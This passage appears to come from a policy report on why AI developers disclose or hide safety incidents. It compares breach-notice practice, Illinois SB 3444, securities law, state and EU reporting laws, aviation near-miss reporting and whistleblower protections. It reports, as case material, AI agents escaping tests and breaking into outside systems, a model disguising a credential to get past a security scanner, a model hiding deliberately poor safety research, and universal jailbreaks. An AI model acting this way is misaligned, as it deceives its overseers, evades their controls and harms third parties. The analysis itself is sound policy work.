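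Courts don't always agree, and the lawyers said they had lost confidence after a 2020 decision involving the bank Capital One. Many have concluded that it is safest not to have a report. None of the 23 lawyers said they always encouraged a written final report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell the investigators not to write one. One lawyer said that when plaintiffs demand the report, it is easier to say, "I'm sorry, we don't have one." An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

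To avoid liability, lawyers also told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited who inside the company could see the findings. They routinely refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing. A company that follows this advice may struggle to fix the weakness that let the attackers in, because the engineers who could fix it never receive a full account.

The interviews show how lawyers reason but not how common each practice is. Lawyers were already coordinating more than 4,000 incidents in 2018, two years before the centre found nearly every notice informative, so their involvement alone can't explain why notices later became less informative. The Capital One decision could have made them more cautious, but the jump in uninformative notices between 2023 and 2024 came well after it. Even without a written report, a company can know the cause of a breach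 and leave it out of the notice.

Some lawyers intervene before anything has gone wrong. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* describes lawyers who tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities, for example with red labels. Courts have mostly refused to treat routine security assessments as privileged, since companies do them in the normal course of business. An AI developer's pre-release tests of a new model look similar, so its lawyers would have the same reason to keep alarming conclusions out of writing.

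Barton-Cooper and Gleave raised the same worry about AI developers but gave no example, and some evidence points the other way. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their models' intrusions in 2026, including missed warnings that a plaintiff's lawyer could use. AI developers also have records that no lawyer has to commission, such as the stored test transcripts in which Anthropic found its incidents. These transcripts show what a model did, but not whether an engineer recognised the danger or warned a manager, and developers can more easily avoid creating records of that.

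Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the documents an investigation produces, whether or not a lawyer ran it, while requiring the company to disclose specific forensic evidence. Engineers could then write frankly, and outsiders would still learn the facts. For an AI developer, those facts might include the model version, the date of the first alert, what the model did and who was affected. The protection would have to be narrow, or companies would use it to withhold records that a court would otherwise see.

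### The dispute over SB 3444

Illinois considered a more direct way to reduce developers' fear of lawsuits. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, and Cutinello reported that it was an OpenAI initiative. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by its model unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) puts the threshold for such harms at death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection also covers cases in which a model helps someone create or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

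In return, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would require the developer to publish a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. The developer could also meet this condition by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a US federal agency.

Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, another opponent, said 90% of Illinois residents his group polled were against exempting AI companies from liability. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes a WIRED report in which he gave the bill a slim chance of passing. Capitol News Illinois reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which passed the House 110–0.

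It is unclear whether immunity would make developers more open, because it would remove lawsuits over concealment as well as lawsuits over disclosed flaws. In the earlier illustration, disclosure cost a company 1% of its value and exposure cost it 3%, so it disclosed if the chance of exposure was at least one in three. If lawsuits made up half of each loss, removing them would leave that threshold unchanged. If they made up half the cost of disclosure but only a sixth of the cost of exposure, the threshold would fall to one in five, and the company would disclose more often. If they made up a larger share of the cost of exposure than of the cost of disclosure, the threshold would rise, and the company would disclose less often.

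The exception for recklessness could make the problem of unwritten reports worse. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known serious risk, so a plaintiff would need evidence of what the developer knew, such as an internal memo warning that a model could help build a weapon. Not knowing would be a much better defence under SB 3444 than under an ordinary negligence standard, which can hold a developer liable for failing to look for the danger. The required transparency report would offset this only if it had to include the serious flaws that staff had found.

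### What shareholders are entitled to know

A developer that sells shares to the public also has duties to investors. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Because the company makes that determination itself, it has some control over when the four days begin, much as companies under state laws can influence the reported date of discovery.

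The SEC rule covers incidents affecting a company's own information systems. It could apply if agents seized control of part of a listed developer's research network, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, provided the damage was material. It would probably not cover a jailbreak that helped a stranger attack a hospital, since the developer's systems would have worked normally. It would be even less likely to cover an unreleased model that deceived its testers.

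Outside such specific duties, US securities law doesn't require a company to tell investors everything they might want to know, but it does forbid materially misleading statements. A developer that assured investors its model was reliably honest, while holding test results that showed otherwise, could face a lawsuit, and would be safer making no claims about honesty. The law can therefore discourage false reassurance without producing a disclosure, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to say less about alignment. A company preparing to go public has less freedom to stay silent, because its prospectus must describe the material risks of investing, but it could still describe them too generally to be useful to other developers.

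Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A flaw that costs $500 million would take 10% of the value of a $5 billion developer but only 0.05% of the value of a $1 trillion one. Damage to reputation or a threat to the main product can make a smaller loss material, but the same flaw is usually less likely to require disclosure at a more valuable company. The law therefore tends to require less disclosure as developers grow more valuable, which fits the hypothesis even if executives are no more secretive than before.

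Google and Meta are publicly traded, but neither announced its models' 2026 intrusions before the press learned of them. Securities law may not have required them to disclose the intrusions, since incidents that did little damage are unlikely to be material to companies of their size.

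## Laws that require frontier developers to report incidents

Companies' duties to customers and investors don't cover most flaws in AI models, so some legislatures have passed reporting laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois will take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also requires reporting. The American laws rarely apply until somebody gets hurt, so they don't cover most jailbreaks and signs of misalignment. California's law also didn't cover the intrusion at Hugging Face.

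### What each law requires

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report any "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
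- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

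The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
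| What counts | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
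| What is published | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029, plus redacted audits | The Code doesn't require publication of incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

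All three states also require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but these laws don't fine them for failing to.

New York originally passed a broader law. It covered cases where a model acted on its own without a user asking it to, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, and the National Law Review adds that it also covered critical failures of a developer's controls. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final, narrower version in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*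 (2026) reports.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the Code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The Code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign in 2025.

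The Code also requires more detail than the state laws. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a report must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Companies must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The state laws require the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer could meet those requirements with a report as uninformative as many data breach notices.

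The EU's fine is the only one that rises with a company's turnover. For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum under the European Commission's *Article 101* would be 3% of that, or €600 million. Even that may be too little to make disclosure the cheaper choice. In the earlier example, which assumed a 20% chance of exposure, the fine had to reach 2% of the company's value to do so. If investors value a developer at 20 times its turnover, a fine of 3% of turnover is only 0.15% of its value.

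Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed their own safety frameworks. Each framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor might find an incident that staff had missed or rated too low. Auditors can see unredacted documents but must follow the company's security rules, which may forbid them to copy anything. The law doesn't require auditors to calculate what share of known flaws the developer has disclosed.

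### A universal jailbreak found by an outsider

Suppose the biologist from the earlier examples finds a universal jailbreak that gets a model to give expert-level help with a pathogen. She tells the developer, which confirms her finding. None of the three state laws requires the developer to tell the government, because nobody has been hurt and the fourth part of the definition covers deception by the model, whereas here she deceived the model.

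If someone used the jailbreak in an attack that killed 60 people, the developer would have to report it, but probably not if the attack killed ten, because the definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Under the European Code, a single death would be enough if the model's involvement led to it. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm would be at most a near miss. The Code doesn't require a separate report for near misses either, because it mentions them only as background to a serious incident.

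The biologist could report the jailbreak herself, because each state must let members of the public report critical safety incidents. But officials can choose whether to review such reports, and the jailbreak would not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that advertised reliable safeguards against biological weapons while knowing of an unfixed universal jailbreak could be breaking the law. As with securities law, the developer could avoid this violation by not making the claim.

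The state laws avoid one weakness of Anthropic's draft severity scale, which could let developers whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak each rate it as minor by pointing to the others. The laws disregard information that people can get elsewhere, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't discount information because a competitor's jailbroken model also provides it.

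### Deception that only the developer has seen

Only the fourth part of the state definition doesn't require actual harm. It was written to cover signs of misalignment, but its conditions exclude many of them, as some of OpenAI's findings show.

The law excludes the tests in which OpenAI told its models to evade monitoring, because those tests were designed to elicit the behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research is harder to classify. Staff first noticed it during ordinary use, and the model hid what it was doing. But it isn't clear that a model "subverts controls or monitoring" by doing research badly, even if the research is about monitoring.

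The long-horizon model that disguised a credential to get past a security scanner is a closer match, because it deceived one of OpenAI's controls while doing a task for staff. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether this demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law doesn't say how large an increase is material, and a company that decides the increase isn't material doesn't have to report the event to the state. People outside the company can't challenge that decision if they don't know about the event.

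Large developers must also send each state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries may be the best way for a government to learn of deception in an unreleased model. But they cover only assessments the developer has made, and they can leave out the individual event that worried the engineers.

The European Code defines deception more broadly, and includes cases where a model notices it is being tested and deliberately does badly. But deception alone isn't a serious incident under the Code. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results, and the AI Office would learn more by asking to see these, as it can, than by waiting for an incident report.

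### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion

California decided that the Hugging Face intrusion didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The text supports that reading:

| Part of the definition | Why it did not apply |
|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights | No known death or bodily injury resulted |
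| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The known damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | OpenAI arguably did lose control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
| Deception of the developer | The models broke out through a software flaw, which isn't obviously deception |

The law excludes evaluations only in its part on deception, and only those designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking, so the exclusion did not cover it, although KQED reported that it did. If the same intrusion had disabled a hospital's systems and injured one patient, the part on loss of control could have applied, and OpenAI would then have had 15 days to report it, even though the models were being tested.

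New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws wouldn't have required a report either. New York's original version probably would have required one, since the models did something no user had asked for and OpenAI's controls failed. OpenAI did talk to law enforcement and other authorities about the intrusion, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, but the state law didn't require it to.

The European Code lists cyberattacks among the incidents developers must report. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its models with the attack, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. It is less clear whether the Act covers an attack that began in an internal test, especially one involving an unreleased model. The EU could not enforce the rules until 2 August. If the Code did apply, Google would have had five days to tell the AI Office about its model's three intrusions, but it could have waited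 seven weeks to tell the public.

None of these deadlines would have helped much with the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June. The Code's deadline runs from when a company knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief, so a regulator there could argue that staff should have understood an alert sooner. California's runs from discovery, which gives more protection to a developer that investigates slowly.

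### Wiener's view and OpenAI's proposed amendments

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required reports of certain events that increased the risk of serious harm, including a model doing something on its own that no user had requested. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong and had worked hard to write a bill Newsom "would sign", but that the work wasn't finished. Pho reported that by September Wiener was saying Newsom should have accepted the original draft.

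OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or under evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger security throughout a model's development.

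OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, under which the model's conduct must be capable of getting past a third party's security and compromising that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion would qualify. The takeover of OpenAI's own research network in early July would not, because no third party was involved. A model deceiving its developers would not qualify either, and the attack on RubyGems might not, since its known harm was disruption.

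The proposal would therefore mostly cover incidents with an outside victim who might discover them anyway. It would still be useful, because victims can miss an intrusion, and the ones Anthropic reached had missed theirs. It would also help OpenAI commercially, because OpenAI had already disclosed its intrusion while Google had not yet disclosed its own. A rule that applies to everyone reduces the commercial harm to a company that would otherwise be the first to disclose.

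OpenAI made the request ten days before California's legislative session ended, which left little time to pass an amendment. In November, reformers still listed it among the changes they wanted. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote that California would need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also wrote that sorting incident reports by urgency is one of the choices that will shape how the law works for years.

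The Carnegie report treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Developers choose and explain their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims. This only works if officials hear about near-disasters, which the current definition of a reportable incident mostly leaves out. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at the California office that receives the incident reports, another works at Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

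### The allegation that OpenAI broke its own rules

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by failing to do this.

The allegation in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) concerns the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May. The framework said OpenAI would assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Higher tiers would require particular safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

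OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It said the newer document only explained how its practices matched legal requirements. OpenAI gave Astra the older framework's highest rating for cyber risk, so it had not hidden that danger.

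That reply doesn't fully answer the complaint. According to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that OpenAI's escaped models had just demonstrated. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise the assessments it made under the framework it publishes to comply with the law. If OpenAI's is the May document, four categories without tiers look like a breach. OpenAI's best defence may be that its framework includes the older document, or that it carried out equivalent assessments under other names. A court would have to decide, and only California's attorney general can bring the case.

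OpenAI's fine would be small, at most $3 million for three violations, but the dispute could have a larger effect on what developers promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that companies choose the rules that the law then holds them to. A developer that promises a specific assessment for every model therefore takes a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. To prevent this, a law would need to require some minimum assessments.

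### How companies have complied with older reporting laws

A company can also file a report on time and leave out the worst part. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise's early written reports to the federal road safety regulator omitted the dragging. Cruise said it had played the full video for California officials, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the first part and had learned about the dragging from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to rely on the video instead of describing the dragging themselves, and that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video.

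The penalties came to about $2.1 million:

- $112,500 to California's utilities regulator;
- $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator;
- a criminal fine of $500,000, under an agreement in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Cruise suffered far more when the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Its chief executive resigned the next month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business about a year later, citing the time and money it would take to compete.

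The Cruise case supports the view that getting caught hiding an incident can hurt a company more than disclosing it, but regulators found out because the crash had a victim and a video. They could also take away Cruise's permit, whereas none of the state AI laws create a permit that the agency receiving reports could suspend if a developer conceals an incident. The EU is better placed, because since August 2026 it has been able to request information, get access to a model and order a recall.

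Medical devices provide evidence from many more companies. US manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one. In a 2025 *BMJ* article, Everhart and colleagues studied about 4.4 million of these reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Companies filed 71% of them on time, 4.5% between one and six months after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than six months. The rest had missing or invalid dates.

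About one in six reports with usable dates was late, even though the duty is decades old and the regulator has real powers. Three manufacturers filed more than half of the late reports. The study could not count events that companies never reported, and it relied on the dates manufacturers gave. It suggests that most companies will comply with a clear duty most of the time, but that a regulator has to check the dates and pursue the worst offenders. Because there are so few frontier developers, a single persistent offender could account for much of the information the government is missing.

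### Floods of reports, leaks and early rules

The medical figures also support the common objection that lower thresholds would bring regulators more reports than they could read. Device makers filed about 110,000 a month. An AI agency that required a full report on every jailbreak could face the same problem on a smaller scale, since one outside tester found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in some models.

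Reporting thresholds could differ by type of event. Few companies train frontier models, and Anthropic found only three intrusions in more than 141,000 test runs, so requiring developers to report every intrusion would be manageable for now. Developers could report the most severe jailbreaks immediately and the rest as quarterly totals. The European Code already lets companies combine similar incidents in one report and write less about minor ones.

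The right threshold also depends on what the regulator wants to do with the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) puts the policy goal first among seven design choices and counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. An agency that wants to punish companies mainly needs cases of actual harm, but one that wants to prevent harm also needs near misses, because a catastrophe can no longer be prevented once it meets California's definition.

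Developers may also fear that reports will leak. A report could contain a working attack or a trade secret, and the agency that holds it would be a target for hackers. The three state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, and they don't require the developer to include the jailbreak prompt or the exploit, so an agency can learn that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens without storing what the model said. All three laws allow an agency to share reports with other agencies, which increases the risk of a leak. California and Illinois tell officials to "strongly consider" the dangers before sharing, while New York leaves this to its office's discretion.

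A related worry is that reports will leak to claimants' lawyers. The European Commission's reporting template says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. This may reassure a company about filing, but claimants could still use the facts in a leaked report.

Because reports are confidential, customers and other developers may learn nothing from them. California's first yearly summary is due in January 2027. The reporting threshold is so high that the summary could accurately list no incidents for a year in which models from four companies broke into other organisations' systems. If it did list one, readers could probably guess the developer, because there are so few frontier developers.

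A third objection is that lawmakers will commit to rules before they understand the technology. California's answer, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it, is to start with transparency and use what it learns to write later rules. Singer and colleagues add that waiting is risky, because serious harm may come before the evidence does. A duty to report is less likely to become outdated than a rule about how to build a model, and the reports provide the information needed to revise it.

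But California's law doesn't require an annual review of its definition of a critical safety incident, the one that failed in July. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New York's new office, by contrast, can consider additional reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature, although a developer might challenge a rule that went far beyond the statute's definition.

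### The prospect of a federal law

Congress could replace all three state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the White House has already issued an executive order meant to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three similar laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three states.

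California and New York can let a developer follow federal incident rules instead of their own if the federal rules are at least as strict, though New York would still get a copy of each report. Illinois also requires the federal standard to match its rules on risk assessments and audits, according to Wilson Sonsini. These clauses therefore wouldn't let a weaker federal rule replace the state duties, but Congress could still override the state laws.

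The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go well beyond incident reports. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. Testers could then find some flaws without relying on the developer to disclose them. They would still miss behaviour that appeared only during training or internal use, unless the programme also gave them access to records of it.

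The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the federal government has called for could collect reports of the jailbreaks that state laws don't cover. If participation were voluntary, though, it would receive only what outsiders and developers chose to send.

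## Protecting the people who report

Voluntary reports come from individuals, who may risk losing a licence, a job or an account by reporting. Engineers who make or witness a mistake, employees who think their company is hiding something, and outsiders who test its models could all reveal a flaw that the developer would rather keep secret. American aviation has spent fifty years getting people to report their own mistakes, so its methods are a good place to start.

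### How pilots report near misses

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles airport, descended too early and hit a mountaintop. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that the airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

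The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched a reporting programme in 1975, but most aviation organisations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) attributes their opposition partly to distrust of the FAA, which could punish the people who reported to it. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the pilots' union told the agency that "you cannot be the recipient of the information". NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over the programme in April 1976. The FAA helps pay for the programme, known as the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and offers limited immunity to people who use it.

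Suppose a pilot misreads a chart, descends below her assigned altitude, notices, climbs back and reports the mistake to NASA. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen her report within five working days, and one may phone her for details. They remove anything that could identify her, return the strip bearing her name as proof that she filed, and destroy the original. A version without names may go into a public database. If the chart was confusing, NASA alerts whoever can correct it but can't order them to do so.

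The FAA may still learn of the descent from radar. It can then investigate and record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- she sent her report within ten days;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she was unfit to fly;
- the FAA hasn't found her in violation during the previous five years.

When someone reports an aviation safety problem to NASA, the FAA can't use the report itself to discipline them unless it concerns a crime or an accident. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

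Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and others sent NASA about 400 reports a month when the program began and now generally send more than 10,000. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In an early case, a controller near Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet on a moonless night, over terrain where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. After receiving a second report of this kind, NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure before anyone crashed.

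NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. More flights and an easier form could also explain the growth in reports. There is better evidence that protection matters from times when the protection changed. When the FAA withdrew immunity from an earlier scheme for reporting near-collisions, reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme. Reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over in 1976, but it's unclear how much of that rise came from immunity alone, because reporters also gained an independent recipient and the support of pilots' groups at the same time.

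### Does immunity excuse negligence?

Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, thought it did, and in 1979 he tried to abolish the waiver. The FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond had a good case against the original terms, under which one person's report protected everyone involved in the incident.

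John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed the size of the damage. About 28% of the blocked cases had lapsed because the FAA did not or could not check with NASA within 45 days. In another 40%, he found faults in the agency's own equipment or procedures. A separate study found that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement matters.

The two sides compromised. A report now protects only the person who files it, and the FAA finishes its investigation, so a repeat offender can't keep claiming immunity. Reports have risen about twentyfold since the early years, which suggests that a scheme can exclude reckless and repeat offenders without frightening off everyone else.

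A regulator that grants this kind of immunity gives up some punishments to learn about mistakes it would mostly never have discovered. This makes little sense after an accident, which reveals the problem anyway, and the FAA's waiver doesn't cover accidents. Illinois's SB 3444 would have done nearly the opposite by shielding developers after a catastrophe. A waiver modelled on aviation's might spare a developer a state fine if its agent accidentally reached the internet, did no harm, and the developer reported it within ten days. Anyone the agent had harmed could still sue, and a developer that had ignored a known fault would get no protection.

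### A scheme for a handful of developers

An aviation report is hard to trace because so many crews fly. To win the support of aviation organisations, the FAA also agreed to delete references to individual airlines and to the make and model of aircraft. The same deletions would work badly for AI, because other developers often need to know the model and version, and a report without names could still have come from only a few companies.

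If an OpenAI engineer had used such a scheme in early June 2026 to report that agents were reaching the internet, a rival might have guessed the company from the details. OpenAI's managers would have known which few people had seen the activity.

The body receiving such reports could keep the narratives confidential and tell other developers only what to look for, such as internet traffic in tests that should run offline. Anthropic found its three intrusions about a day after it began searching its records, so with a one-sentence warning in June, it could have found them weeks earlier.

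An AI reporting scheme would also need a different kind of immunity from the FAA's. Pilots want the FAA's waiver because the FAA can take away their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and the state reporting laws fine the company. An engineer mainly fears retaliation from the employer, so an AI scheme would need to ban retaliation against individuals and, separately, give companies a limited waiver of fines.

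Aviation's reporting system suits the many businesses that use AI agents better than the few that build them. If an agent tries to delete a customer's database and fails because its password has expired, an IT manager could report the near miss with little risk that anyone would recognise the source. The report could name the AI model but not the business. Fifty such reports about one model would show its developer and a regulator a pattern that no single business could see. But the recipient would need enough staff to read them. InvestigateWest once reported that NASA's team fully processed only 20% of its reports because funding had not kept up with volume.

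A confidential scheme mostly reduces the harm a developer suffers from reporting (d in the earlier illustration), because neither customers nor journalists learn which company had the problem. It would help most with a developer that would warn others if doing so did it little harm. It would do little about one determined to hide a flaw, unless engineers could report without the company's permission, which would also raise the chance of detection.

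### What keeps employees quiet

Employees can see training runs, internal tests and severity ratings, and some know when managers have decided not to disclose a flaw. They are often the only people who could reveal signs of misalignment in an unreleased model, but they could lose a great deal by doing so.

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to San Francisco Public Press, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders told a Senate hearing that anyone who refused would lose all their equity, and that those who signed couldn't tell anyone they had. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million of vested equity at stake. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

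In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

OpenAI's old terms show most directly how commercial value can reduce disclosure. If the company's shares had risen tenfold, refusing to sign would have put nearly $20 million at risk instead of $2 million, even if nobody at OpenAI had become more secretive. Employees who hold shares also lose money when bad news lowers the price, even if their contracts let them speak. But rising share prices can also make reporting easier, since someone who has already sold shares for several million dollars can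 better afford to lose a job.

Dismissal is harder to regulate than a contract because a company can give another reason for it. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is a warning to remaining staff.

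### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers as well as imposing reporting duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* examines these protections in detail. Any employee may tell the authorities about a suspected violation of the law, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to report a critical safety incident. A smaller group, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of such incidents, may also report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but SB 53 doesn't protect them if they go to the press.

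Large developers must also give this smaller group an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief the board every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation, the law can shift the burden of proof to the employer, which would help the employee in a dispute over the reason for a dismissal. The state's own penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a reported danger doesn't involve a violation.

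Early drafts of Senator Scott Wiener's bill protected contractors, board members and all employees. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 restricted both who could report a danger and which dangers counted. California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee staff wrote that lawmakers had narrowed the bill as a whole to address opponents' concerns, but there is no public record of who asked for the whistleblower changes. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, saying that companies feared for their trade secrets and that some staff might abuse broad protections. The fear about trade secrets is a weak reason to limit reports made to the attorney general, because the California Legislature exempted those reports from public records requests.

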